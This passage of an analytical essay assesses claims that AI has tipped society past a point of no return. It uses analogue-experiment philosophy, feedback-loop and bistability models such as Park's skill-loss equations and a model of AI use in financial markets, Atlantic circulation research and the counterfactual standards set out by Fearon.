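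Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turn this into a theorem about probability. Let X be the assumption that very short waves make no real difference to the radiation. If X is true, Hawking's model is more likely to fit black holes and Unruh's is more likely to fit the fluid. Detecting the sound makes Unruh's model more probable, which makes X more probable, which makes Hawking's model more probable. The argument works as long as one is not already certain whether X is true.

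They also show that the support levels off. However many kinds of dumb hole physicists build, the probability that Hawking's model fits cannot rise by more than

(1 − x)(p − q)

where x is the initial probability of X, p is the probability that the model fits black holes if X is true, and q is the probability that it fits if X is false. The ceiling exists because the experiments bear on black holes only by way of X. At most they can make us certain of X, and then the probability that Hawking's model fits is p. Further dumb holes cannot help with the other ways in which the model might be wrong about black holes.

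In their numerical example, p − q is 0.8 and each successful experiment is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false. If X starts with an even chance of being true, one successful analogue experiment adds 12 percentage points to the probability of the claim about the target system. Two add 23, three add 30, four add 34, and an endless series would add 40. Karim Thébault, one of the four philosophers, had earlier written that such support could be "conclusive", but a later version of *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) corrects the word to "substantial". Given the 40-point limit, "conclusive" was too strong.

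Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, think that even "substantial" is too strong a word for this confirmation. They argue that the case for it begs the question. An experiment on a fluid can show that anything Hawking's theory correctly describes will radiate, but physicists wanted to know whether the theory correctly describes black holes. Dardashti and colleagues assume in their calculation that X bears on black holes. Crowther and colleagues object that further laboratory work could therefore make us ever more certain that black holes radiate "without ever looking at a black hole".

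They compare this with an argument about consciousness. Suppose someone thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, and that the population of China as a whole might be organised that way. Each conscious human she meets might count as a little more evidence for her theory, and so for the claim that China is conscious. A critic would reply that meeting more humans doesn't address whether China is conscious.

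Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, take a position between these two. They think dumb holes support Hawking's prediction in the same limited way that a drug trial on mice supports a prediction about humans. They rely on the philosopher Mary Hesse's three conditions for such an argument. People must be able to recognise the similarities without first accepting the theory in question, the similarities must be relevant to the predicted effect, and no known difference can undermine the comparison.

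They also have a good reply to Crowther and colleagues. Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains because the wavy edge of its lit part looked like the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. His argument assumed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had yet confirmed. If arguments from analogues were worthless until every such assumption was confirmed, Galileo's would have been worthless.

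The disagreement is largely about how much weight to give the connection between the two systems before anyone has done an experiment. Crowther and colleagues accept that the probability must go up a little if one grants that X bears on black holes, but object that this is what is in doubt. Nappo and Cangiotti agree with Dardashti and colleagues that the probability goes up, but think that the support is modest and that additional analogues soon add little.

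### From agents to civilization

Civilization is in some ways harder to study through analogues than a black hole, because it has no agreed equations to compare with the analogue's. De Marzo's curve resembles the curve for magnets, but Hesse called this kind of resemblance between formulas a formal analogy, and it gives little support by itself. For example, formulas from quantum mechanics sometimes fit financial prices, although shares are not particles.

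Hesse's conditions are also harder to meet here. The most relevant similarity is that people, like the agents, tend to follow a majority. That could matter for claims about opinions, habits and social norms, such as the claim that students will never again think it normal to write their own essays. It is much less relevant to claims that surgeons lose their skills or that states come to depend on automated weapons, since neither requires anyone to copy a majority.

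Known differences could also undermine the comparison. People remember what they thought yesterday, can invent a third option, and mostly see the opinions of friends and colleagues rather than everyone's. The laws, buildings and contracts around them change slowly. Even the apparent similarity may mislead. A language model may give the majority opinion because a long list of similar answers makes another such answer the most likely continuation, while a person may do so to avoid a quarrel. These two causes could produce the same curve in the laboratory but different behaviour elsewhere.

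The philosophers would give conflicting advice about this. According to another of Dardashti and colleagues' theorems, we learn more about the target from an experiment if we were less sure beforehand that our model fits the analogue. This would favour experiments on AI agents, whose workings are poorly understood. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that researchers need to understand the analogue well to know what they have observed. Their advice seems better here, because we are unsure why agents conform, and whether the result carries over to people depends on the reason.

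Civilization is the easier target in one respect, though. Crowther and colleagues' objection depends on the target being out of reach, so that nobody can check whether the model fits it. Researchers can't rerun civilization, but they can survey people and measure how they respond to what others do. They can therefore gather evidence for or against the model's fit, even though they can't test the tipping claim itself.

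### How much an analogue can add

An example with invented numbers shows why such evidence matters more than additional experiments on analogues. Take the claim that AI has tipped the world into a state in which students no longer write their own essays. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model which describes the agents also fits civilization. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true if the model fits, and a 20% chance if it does not, because the world might have tipped in some other way. The overall chance that the claim is true is

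0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23

Now suppose that researchers run a perfect series of experiments on the analogue, which shows that the claim is certainly true if the model fits. The 50% becomes 100%, and the overall chance becomes

0.10 × 1.00 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

This work raised the claim's overall probability from 23% to 28%. A hundred more experiments on the same analogue would not raise it further, because the claim's probability under the model is already 100%. If the experiments had instead shown that the claim is certainly false under the model, its overall probability would have fallen only to 18%, so an analogue this loosely connected to its target can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

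The result changes a great deal with the chance that the model fits:

| Chance that the model fits civilization | Claim's chance before the experiments | Claim's chance after perfect experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 28% |
| 20% | 26% | 36% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% |
| 80% | 44% | 84% |

The calculation assumes that the experiments don't change the 10%, which isn't quite true. If the same model worked for agents, music fans and people naming faces, it would be reasonable to think it a bit more likely to work for countries, which is the kind of support Dardashti and colleagues have in mind. So far the evidence is mixed. The three systems share a tendency to follow others, but the music fans let the best songs recover, and the website's users cancelled out unfair down-votes.

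Raising the 10% substantially would take independent evidence that the same mechanism operates in civilization and in the same proportions. Engineers who test model ships in a tank have evidence of both. They know that the waves a ship makes depend on gravity at any size, and which proportion to preserve. A model at one twenty-fifth of the length has to move at one fifth of the speed to make the same pattern of waves. If they ran the model at the full ship's speed, the results would be misleading.

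For a social norm, the proportions to compare would be conformity, bias and the share of committed people. The evidence on group size is somewhat reassuring. Centola and colleagues found in simulations that the threshold stayed about the same between 20 and 100,000 people. De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that conformity held steady or rose a little, while bias tended to fall. But in both cases every member could meet or see every other, which is not true of eight billion people. De Marzo and colleagues also note that an agent responds to the majority it sees rather than the real one, so a minority that posts more than its share has influence beyond its numbers. The proportion that matters may therefore be the share of people who *seem* to use AI, which surveys of actual use would not measure.

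Researchers could measure conformity directly by telling randomly chosen pupils how many of their classmates write with AI, using true figures from classes with high or low use, and seeing how much the pupils' own habits change. Repeating this with figures for the school, the region and the country would show whether conformity is similar at each level. If it were below 1 for the larger groups, the model would predict no tipping there, and a claim based on the agents would lose most of its support.

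If it stayed above 1, researchers could use the boundary to make a risky prediction. Before a term-long campaign against writing with AI, they could name the schools where pupils would go back to it afterwards and the schools where the change would last. Correct predictions across many schools, and then across some of the workplaces and countries that serve as partial replicates, would justify a probability well above 10% that the model fits. Predictions no more accurate than guessing would justify a probability below 10%, however many groups of chatbots had tipped in the meantime.

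## Models of the feedback loops

De Marzo and colleagues measured how a single AI agent answers and then calculated what fifty of them would do. Several researchers have tried something similar with society, writing equations for how people's skills, habits and use of AI affect one another and working out where the loop leads. Anyone can run such a model forwards and backwards as often as they like, which nobody can do with civilization. But the modeller chooses the equations, and that choice can determine whether the model has a tipping point before any data are used.

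### Loop gain

Suppose ten pupils at a school start writing their essays with AI. Seeing this, five classmates do the same, then two or three more, and so on. The loop gain, the further change that each unit of change causes on one trip round the loop, is 0.5 here. Each round is half the size of the last, and together they add up to 20 pupils, twice the original push. For any gain g below 1, the loop multiplies a push by

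1/(1 − g)

| Loop gain | What ten pupils become |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 185 after ten rounds, 640 after twenty, with no final total |

When the gain is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before, and the growth continues until something limits it. At a gain of 1.1, a school of 1,000 would run out of pupils on about the twenty-fifth round. When the gain is just below 1, small measurement errors matter a great deal. A researcher who knows only that the gain is between 0.7 and 0.9 cannot tell whether the loop roughly triples a push or multiplies it by ten.

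The gain of a loop usually depends on the state of the system. In the cubic equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, the restraint x³ balances r + x at every resting point. A small rise in x therefore leads to a further rise 1/(3x²) times as large, and this ratio is the gain. At the lower stable resting point, the gain is 0.33 when r is 0, 0.54 when r is 0.3, and 0.84 when r is 0.38. It reaches 1 at x = −0.58, where that resting point disappears.

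A system with two stable states therefore needs a gain below 1 at each of them and above 1 somewhere in between. A gain of 0.5 for AI use in schools today would not rule out a threshold further on, and a gain of 1.5 would not be enough to show that there are two stable states. Smartphones spread with a gain above 1 for years, but a world with very few smartphones was never a stable alternative to a world full of them. Even a gain above 1 in the middle does not guarantee two stable states. De Marzo's agents have a maximum gain of 2 when their conformity is 2, but with a bias of 0.3 the group has only one stable state.

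Johannes Lohmann makes a related point about the climate in *Predicting tipping points*. A self-reinforcing feedback can produce an alternative stable state only if a stabilising feedback eventually outweighs it and responses are not proportional to their causes. People who warn of vicious circles tend to describe the self-reinforcing feedback in detail and leave out the other two conditions.

The stabilising part may be invisible while the growth lasts. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) is a preprint about the "AI singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself at an explosive pace. Its equation treats AI capability as X and outside effort, such as investment, as F:

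dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

Once X has broken away, it reaches infinity in a finite time if q is zero and levels off near 1/q if q is positive. With a and p set to 1, the versions with q = 0 and q = 0.01 both break away when F passes about 0.25, and their growth rates differ by at most 0.0015 while X is below 1. Yet the first goes to infinity and the second levels off near 100. No realistic measurement made early in the climb would tell them apart. The preprint offers X as an analogy and does not tie it to any measure of AI.

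In *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, Wang derives the exact condition under which one feedback loop produces a trap. People who turn to AI for company and advice let their human relationships weaken, and weaker relationships make AI more attractive and harder to give up. When casual users soon become dependent and relationships wear away as fast as they rebuild, the trap can exist alongside a healthy state only if the extra pull of AI on people without human support exceeds the rate at which such people give it up by themselves.

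An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of the isolation effect matters. Suppose people without support give up AI at a rate of 0.1, full support adds another 0.1 to that rate, and ordinary imitation recruits new users at a rate of 0.15. If isolation adds 0.05 to the recruitment rate, reliance on AI dies out from any starting level. If it adds 0.5, reliance still dies out when few people are dependent, but once more than about 13% are, and relationships have weakened to match, it settles at 77% of the population. A diagram of the loop would look the same in both cases.

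### An equation for lost skill

Park and colleagues use two equations to model the loop that worries many people, in which people hand tasks to AI, lose the skill through lack of practice, and then hand over more. The state variables are human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate, D, both from 0 to 1. The model fits the maths scores of 15 countries.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

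dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first term of the capability equation represents learning. People learn faster when they already know something, more slowly as they approach mastery, and only from the tasks they still do themselves. The small number ε lets them start learning again from zero capability. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the delegation equation, people delegate more whenever the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and the term with δ adds pressure from everyone else who delegates. K is 1 when AI does as well as human experts.

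For any K below 1, these equations have two stable states: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with full delegation. The full-capability state stops being stable at K = 1. Park and colleagues emphasise a lower threshold, about K = 0.85, which comes from simulations of 100 people with some randomness added. In these simulations, average capability stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They estimate K by averaging AI models' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later models at 0.94 to 0.96. If they are right, AI crossed the 0.85 threshold more than three years ago.

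But nothing special happens in the equations at K = 0.85. It is the point where the simulated average falls most steeply, and it depends on where the simulated people start, which is a capability of about 0.8 with 10% of tasks delegated. In the paper's own supplement, populations that start at 0.95 with 2% delegated keep nearly all their skill at every K below 1. Chance isn't needed to explain the lower threshold, though Park and colleagues attribute it to chance pushing individuals over the boundary between the two states. With their baseline rates and K = 0.85, the boundary passes through a capability of 0.94 with 9% delegated, so a population that starts at 0.8 with 10% delegated is already on the side that leads to skill loss.

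The date is also sensitive to the data used. Park and colleagues note that using a disputed estimate of GPT-4's result on the American bar exam would lower the model's K to 0.83, just under the threshold.

A larger problem arises when K reaches 1, where Park and colleagues cap it. GPT-4.1 already reaches the cap on two of the four tests. At or above 1, the equations lead to total dependence for any skill. But chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s, and people still learn chess, partly by practising against the programs. Park and colleagues would reply that chess, like arithmetic on a calculator, is too narrow to matter, since they argue that a tool's "scope" explains why calculators are harmless and AI may not be. Scope plausibly matters, but neither equation includes it.

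### What the data constrain

Park and colleagues first estimated the forgetting rate β from four fields, using one figure from each. They assumed that skill decays at a constant rate and solved for the rate that gives the reported decline. The last column of the table converts their results to a common unit, and the last row comes from their separate fit to school scores.

| Field | Decline | Over | β in the paper | β per year |
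|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | – |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 1.0 |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 0.12 |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 0.024 |
| National maths scores | – | 2003–2022 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Because each field has one data point and one adjustable constant, the model is guaranteed to match the data. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and emphasize that one model structure suits all four fields. But the only part of that structure they used here is constant decay, which has no feedback loop or threshold. Their claim that the four rates span a factor of about 25 compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same unit of time, the colonoscopy rate is more than 40 times the flying rate and 250 times the rate for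 school scores.

Some of the declines are also weakly supported. The 30% for GPS comes from a correlation between people's GPS use and their spatial memory. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks in a simulator, which Park and colleagues read as a 38% loss of skill. The pupils with GPT-4 had learned less than their classmates, which is different from forgetting.

The fit to school scores looks much stronger, with an R² of 0.946 across 102 scores from 15 countries. But Park and colleagues used only the capability equation, replacing D with each country's recorded internet adoption. They left out the delegation equation and K. The feedback loop was therefore open because capability could not affect delegation, and no value of K could have appeared as a threshold, whatever the scores had been.

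Much of the 95% probably reflects lasting differences between countries, since Indonesia scored far below Finland throughout. Two simpler models without a threshold have higher R² values, 0.961 for exponential decay and 0.981 for a straight line per country. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has 3 constants, while exponential decay has 16 and the straight lines have 30. On BIC, a score that penalises extra constants and is better when lower, their model gets 521, compared with 547 for exponential decay and 541 for the straight lines.

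That count leaves out each country's starting value, which an equation for how capability changes needs. These values presumably came from the data. Counting 15 of them as adjustable would raise the BIC by about 69 points to 590, the worst of the three.

Park and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that "current evidence supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions". They list bistability and the critical threshold among the unsupported predictions and ask readers to treat the threshold as a hypothesis. The abstract gives a different impression because it says the calibrated model "identifies" the threshold.

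The data suggest that unaided skill declines in some settings where people rely on machines, at very different rates. The two stable states come from the form of the equations. For instance, the factor D(1 − D), which is not based on any measurement, means that once people delegate everything, nobody ever takes a task back, however good or bad the AI is.

### Taking the AI away on paper

A model that forecasts irreversible dependence should make sensible predictions about what happens when the AI goes away. Two tests of this using Park's equations give surprising results.

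The first is to set K to zero, so that the AI can do nothing. Close to the dependent state, the share of tasks that people still do themselves shrinks at the rate γK + δ. With K = 0 this rate is δ, which is still positive, so the dependent state remains stable. People keep delegating every task to the AI because everybody else does. With the baseline rates, delegation rises whenever D is greater than H, so a population with a capability of 0.4 that delegates half its tasks would become completely dependent on the AI.

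Social pressure of this kind makes sense when people are deciding whether to adopt a working product, but not when the product has stopped working. One could repair the equation by multiplying the pressure by K. The dependent state would then no longer persist if the AI disappeared completely, but even a very poor AI would sustain it, because people with no skill at all would do worse without it. Park and colleagues explain irreversibility by the loss of the skill needed for relearning, but in their equations δ keeps people in the dependent state once the AI is gone.

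The second way is to force D to zero, as a strict ban would, and see how fast people relearn. The capability equation is then simple enough to solve. The time to get from nothing to half capability is

ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / (α(1 + ε))

which comes to 4.6/α for ε = 0.01 and 1.4/α for ε = 0.25. Park and colleagues give 1/(αε) instead, or 100/α for the smaller value. With the α of 0.05 that they use in simulations, that makes 2,000 time units, against 92 from the exact solution. They took the speed at which relearning begins and assumed that it never picks up. In their own equation it does pick up, because every bit of recovered skill speeds up the rest. Their simulations of recovery, reported elsewhere in the same paper, took 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25, close to the exact solution and nowhere near 2,000.

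What a time unit means depends on which α one uses. The fit to school scores gives α = 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.038, and the unit there has to be a year. At that rate, a country scoring 500 with 90% of its people online would lose about 1.6 points a year, or 30 points from 2003 to 2022. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, actually fell by 28. If the unit were a month, the loss would run to hundreds of points. In years, then, the time to regain half of full capability is:

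| Learning rate α | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 570 years | 180 years |
| 0.013 | 350 years | 110 years |
| 0.038 | 120 years | 38 years |

The paper's statement that recovery would take centuries still holds after the correction if one accepts the fitted α, but that value is hard to accept. Children start with no mathematics and reach a respectable level in about ten years, so a learning rate that implies a century or more can't be the rate at which people learn when taught. The fit instead measured how national averages changed as more people went online.

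The same time scale applies to the loss of capability. Park and colleagues say that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. At the β of 0.004 from the school scores, ten years of complete delegation would reduce capability by only 4%, and halving it would take about 170 years. Losing most of a skill within a decade requires a much faster rate, such as the one for GPS (about 70% lost) or colonoscopy (nearly all lost). Forecasting a quick collapse and a recovery lasting centuries thus requires a forgetting rate from one field and a learning rate from another.

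The table also shows that uncertainty in α affects recovery time more than uncertainty in ε does. Raising ε 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, shortens recovery by a factor of about three, while varying α alone across its uncertain range changes it nearly fivefold. To learn whether a lost skill could come back, measuring how fast people relearn would be more useful than estimating how much residual knowledge survives.

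### A market that cannot go back

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models the same worry quite differently, using financial markets. Fund managers choose between AI and their own judgment, and a manager who departs from the crowd and does badly may be fired. As this career pressure increases, AI use grows gradually up to a threshold and then jumps, until nearly everyone relies on it.

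Three processes make managers' reliance on AI dangerous. AI systems trained on similar data make similar mistakes. The prices they move affect companies' real fortunes and then enter the data used to train the next systems. And managers who rely on AI get worse at judging for themselves. Meng and Chen remove each process from their model in turn. If the AI systems' mistakes are independent, there is no trap. If prices don't feed back, there is a trap but it does no extra damage. If managers' skill doesn't erode, the market leaves the AI-dominated state at the same level of career pressure at which it entered, so there is no hysteresis. If skill erodes, the pressure has to fall below the entry level before managers go back to their own judgment, and the gap between the two levels widens the longer they have relied on AI.

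Meng and Chen prove this last result as a theorem, but it needs some caution. Earlier in the paper they show that at intermediate levels of pressure the market already has two stable states, with low and high AI use, before any skill has eroded. Which state such a system is in normally depends on its history, as in the cubic equation at r = 0. In the theorem, present conditions alone determine where the market settles, which seems to assume away this dependence on history. Perhaps skill erosion only widens a gap that already exists.

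On either reading, the key quantity to measure is κ, the rate at which human judgment loses precision while managers rely on AI. Meng and Chen set it to 0.02 in their simulations, a figure taken from research on forgetting rather than estimated from markets. In each time step, the variance of a manager's errors grows by κ times the manager's reliance on AI, or 1% for a manager who relies on AI half the time. If a step is a trading day, as in the simulations, the variance grows twelvefold in a year. If 0.02 were an annual rate, the variance would grow by 22% in twenty years. Dependence would therefore develop almost immediately at the daily rate but be only a minor problem at the annual rate.

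Meng and Chen analysed 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 investment managers in the United States and found that portfolios became more alike after 2016, with a similarity index rising from 0.089 to 0.100. This is relevant to herding, but holdings data cannot show what the managers would have bought without AI. Meng and Chen also estimate that the loop from AI trades to prices and back has a gain of 0.15 to 0.35. A gain in that range would amplify a shock by 18% to 54%, which is serious for a bank but far from a runaway. In the model, the jump in AI use comes from a different loop, in which managers copy one another, and the estimate for the price loop does not apply to it.

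Researchers could measure κ by having managers make some forecasts without AI before they adopt it, while they use it, and after they give it up. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway did parts of this with doctors.

### The Atlantic, where the feedback is known physics

The vagueness of human behaviour is probably not the only reason these models struggle. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a good case for checking whether a feedback with solid physics behind it would settle the matter. The current carries salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks, which helps keep the current going. If the current weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water gets fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the current weakens further.

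Oceanographers have studied this feedback for decades. *Conservation Constraints and Distributed Advective Memory in a Reduced Model* (2026) notes that when modellers add fresh water and then remove it, hysteresis appears in models of every level of detail, from a few connected boxes of water to full simulations of ocean and atmosphere. However, in 34 models a weakened circulation persisted under extreme forcing because winds in the Southern Ocean drew up deep water.

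*Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) presents twelve simulations in which the deep part of the circulation shuts down. When modellers extended the highest-emission scenario to 2300, the shutdown occurred in every model. Part of the disagreement with the 34 models may be over dates and definitions. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks look two centuries further ahead, and they count the circulation as shut down even though a shallow remnant survives, because the remnant no longer warms Europe.

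They then write that there are "no means to assess" whether the remnant is a stable state or whether the circulation would eventually recover. They know only that the remnant can last for many centuries, which in their view makes its exact stability "somewhat academic". That may be reasonable for planning the next hundred years, but a claim about a point of no return depends on whether the circulation would recover.

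Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks also ask whether the current collapses too easily in the models, though for years researchers mostly suspected the opposite. Direct measurements of the current between 2005 and 2023 show no significant trend, and some models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases. So specialists disagree about both the direction and the size of the models' error.

van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that a single climate model can give opposite answers. (Börner and Dijkstra are also behind the test for tipping events in a single record.) When they slowly add fresh water, the model has a clear tipping point at about half a million cubic metres a second, some 65 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet. When they raise carbon dioxide by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation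 survives warming of 5.5 °C. When they raise it by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the circulation collapses at about 2 °C. The actual rise in recent years has been 2.6.

Van Westen and colleagues avoid the term "tipping point" for the carbon dioxide runs because it is unclear whether greenhouse warming takes the model past a threshold at which the present state disappears, or whether the collapsed state would last beyond 2500, when the runs end. The outcome also depends on how much extra fresh water they added. The model's circulation is known to be too stable, so they kept a large flow of fresh water running in all of these experiments. With a smaller flow, the circulation recovered in a middle-emission scenario in which it had collapsed with the larger flow.

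Reversing the driver would help, but modellers seldom do it because each run takes a lot of computing time. Huntingford, Ritchie and Clarke (2026), in *A simple dynamical system for representing climate tipping points with hysteresis*, note that very few simulations with the most detailed climate models bring the warming back down. They offer a simple equation that can stand in for the detailed models, but its user has to supply both the temperature at which the system tips and the lower temperature at which it returns. The equation is useful for exploring what would follow from those temperatures, but it cannot find the return point.

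In practice, the modeller also supplies the return point in Park's equations. The equations look more ambitious because they produce a return point, or the lack of one, as a result, but that result comes from their form and from values of δ and ε that nobody measured.

### What would make a model persuasive

Models of AI and society could borrow standards from climate science. *Predicting tipping points* recommends looking for agreement between data, theory, physical understanding and simulation. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks break the collapse of the Atlantic circulation into a chain of six links, from surface warming to sea ice growth, and propose checking each link by comparing coarse models with finer ones and with observations where they exist. Testing each link separately gives more reason to trust a model than checking only its final result, because errors in two links can cancel out.

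Park's loop has at least four links: how fast people forget, how fast they relearn, how strongly a better AI tempts them to delegate, and how much they follow others. Only the forgetting rate has anything close to separate measurements. Park and colleagues call for randomised trials to measure the learning and forgetting rates, but not δ, the social pressure that keeps people dependent once the AI has gone. An experiment could measure δ directly by giving people an AI that has become worse than they are, telling some of them that most of their colleagues still use it, and seeing who goes back to doing the work themselves.

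Agreement between models adds support only if they could have disagreed. Park's model and Meng and Chen's both lead to lasting dependence, but they also both assume that disuse erodes skill, so their agreement largely repeats a shared assumption. Wang's trap arises from neglected friendships and does not involve skill, so it gives more independent support to the general idea that people can get stuck, but it doesn't show whether surgeons or fund managers can. Disagreement can be more informative. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks want to compare models in which the circulation collapses with those in which it doesn't, to find the link responsible. Modellers of AI could do the same by applying several models to one case, such as a firm that gives up AI after two years, and tracing why the results differ.

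Correctly predicting data that nobody used to build a model is also strong evidence for it, provided that its rivals predict something else. Pupils took the next round of the international maths tests in 2025, after Park's data end. For a country where nearly everyone is online, Park's fitted equation predicts a loss of about 1.6 points a year, while extending the old OECD average in a straight line predicts about 1.5. The predictions are so close that the 2025 scores can't help distinguish a threshold from a gentle slope.

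Recovery is a better test of Park's capability equation, under which people who have lost most of a skill should recover slowly at first and then faster. Getting from 20% to 30% of full capability should take about 1.3 times as long as getting from 50% to 60%. If skill instead returned at a rate proportional to what is missing, the first stretch would take only about 0.6 times as long as the second. Monthly tests could distinguish these two patterns. Researchers would not have to wait for AI to erode anyone's abilities, because many adults have almost completely lost a language they learned at school, and some would be willing to relearn it.

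## Counterfactual reasoning about points of no return

A claim that civilization has passed a point of no return implies that no remedy would work. An experiment on relearning would test only one remedy, and nobody will ever try most of the others. The case for the claim therefore has to include arguments about what would happen if people tried those remedies. Philosophers call such statements *counterfactuals*, and historians and political scientists have long disagreed about when to believe one.

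### Actions, goals and deadlines

The claim is easier to examine in a formal version:

> A state is past the point of no return, relative to a set of actions A, a goal G and a time limit T, if no sequence of actions from A takes the system from that state to G within T.

For a claim about schools, G might be the 2019 share of fifteen-year-olds who could write a page of argument unaided, T might be ten years, and A might be every action education ministries can take under present law. If chance affects the outcome, the claimant also has to choose a probability threshold, for example by claiming that no sequence of actions has more than a 5% chance of reaching G in time.

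Adding an action to A, the set of actions considered, can't make recovery harder, since people could still do everything they could do before. Neither can a later deadline or a less demanding goal. An analyst can therefore make almost any state look irreversible by listing very few actions, or recoverable by listing actions that nobody could carry out.

The cubic equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ shows how much depends on A. Suppose r is 0, x is resting in the upper state at 1, and people want to return it to the lower state at −1. They need to get x below zero, because from there it falls to −1 by itself, even with r back at 0. The table shows what happens if they cut r at once and hold it at the lower value.

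| Lowest r that people can reach | What happens to x | Past the point of no return, with a deadline of 10 units? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | It settles at 0.79 | Yes, and with any other deadline |
| −0.4 | It crosses zero after about 17 units | Yes |
| −0.5 | It crosses zero after about 5 units | No |
| −1.0 | It crosses zero after about 1.4 units | No |

The system is the same in every row. It recovers if people can lower the driver to −0.5, but never if they can lower it only to −0.3.

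Whether an action works also depends on how long people keep it up. If they hold r at −0.5 for only four units and then stop, x falls to about 0.32 and climbs back to 1. Six units would have been enough. A country that abandoned a ban on AI in schools after two years, having seen little improvement, might have stopped too soon or might already have done enough.

Remedies that fail separately can also work together. Cutting r to −0.3 is not enough by itself. Pushing x down by 0.5 while r stays at 0 also fails, because x recovers from 0.5 to 1. But with r at −0.3, the same push takes x from 0.79 to 0.29, below the watershed at 0.34, and x keeps falling. So if a partial restriction on AI and a retraining programme each failed when tested separately, that would not show that schools were past the point of no return.

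Disputes about AI and points of no return are therefore often disputes about what governments or firms could still do. Two officials might agree on the equation and the present value of x but disagree about whether the lowest attainable r is −0.3 or −0.5, because one thinks countries can at most restrict AI in their own classrooms, while the other thinks the few countries that make advanced chips could agree to limit the supply. Evidence about treaties, smuggling and chip factories might settle that disagreement, but more data on pupils' writing won't.

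A claim that governments could no longer reverse course also depends on what "could" means. Governments may be physically able to do something that no government is willing to do. If unwillingness counts as inability, the claim becomes a forecast of how politicians will behave, and a change of government can falsify it.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Holland's problem, that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, is worse here than in medicine. When a patient either has an operation or doesn't, only one alternative goes unobserved. If a government makes one yes-or-no decision about AI each year for ten years, there are 1,024 possible sequences of decisions, and we can observe at most one.

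A claim that civilization has passed a point of no return is easier to refute than to confirm. If civilization reaches the goal before the deadline, the claim is false, whichever action brought about the recovery, and showing this doesn't require a second civilization. But if the deadline passes without a recovery, the claim may still be false, because people may have had a sequence of actions that would have worked and not taken it.

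Many warnings about AI also concern the past, such as "If the world had paused AI in 2023, people would have kept control of it." If that is true, and nothing people can do now would restore control, the world passed the point of no return some time after the pause would have begun. The historical record alone is unlikely to show when. Börner and Dijkstra warn that a break in a record, though often labeled the tipping point, generally does not mark a critical threshold. The date has to come from an argument about what a pause would have done.

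### Standards for a single case

Fearon's (1991) *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* explains in statistical terms why counterfactual arguments are hard to avoid. Degrees of freedom are the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. With one case and one possible cause, that is −1, so the data cannot support any conclusion about the cause. Researchers can then look for other real cases or imagine one. They cannot observe another civilization that paused AI, so they have to imagine one.

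An imagined case gives no frequencies to count, but Fearon thinks it can still be more or less credible, depending on the general principles and historical facts behind it. He says the principles must have support independent of the hypothesis, and he describes this kind of confirmation as only indirectly empirical.

He illustrates it with the origins of the First World War. Stephen Van Evera blamed the war partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that striking first brought enormous advantages. He asked what rational leaders would have done in July 1914 if they had known how strong defence really was, and concluded that they would have mobilised more slowly and could have kept the crisis local. Scott Sagan replied that other things would have changed too, because powers with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies,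 and this might have led to other wars.

Sagan's objection is about what philosophers call *cotenability*, the requirement that the supposed change be possible without other changes that would also affect the outcome. A worldwide pause in 2023 does badly by this standard because it would have required the United States and China to agree, inspectors to visit data centres, and companies to forgo a great deal of money. Governments capable of arranging all that might have kept control of AI without a pause, so a good outcome could not be credited to the pause alone.

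Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to meet the standard more easily than big ones such as nationalism. We can easily imagine one company delaying one model by six months in an otherwise unchanged 2023. But its rivals would have carried on, and it is hard to see how the delay would have kept AI under control. Imagining a more powerful pause requires changing more of the surrounding history.

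A common reply to talk of a pause is that nobody would have agreed to one. Fearon would not accept this as an objection to the causal claim, because whether something had to happen has no direct bearing on whether it caused what came next. A driver's drunkenness can cause a crash even if the driver was bound to drink. The reply does matter for a claim about a point of no return, because a pause that nobody could have arranged does not belong in A. Imagining such a pause can still be a sound way to explain a loss of control, but it is not evidence that people once had a way to prevent it.

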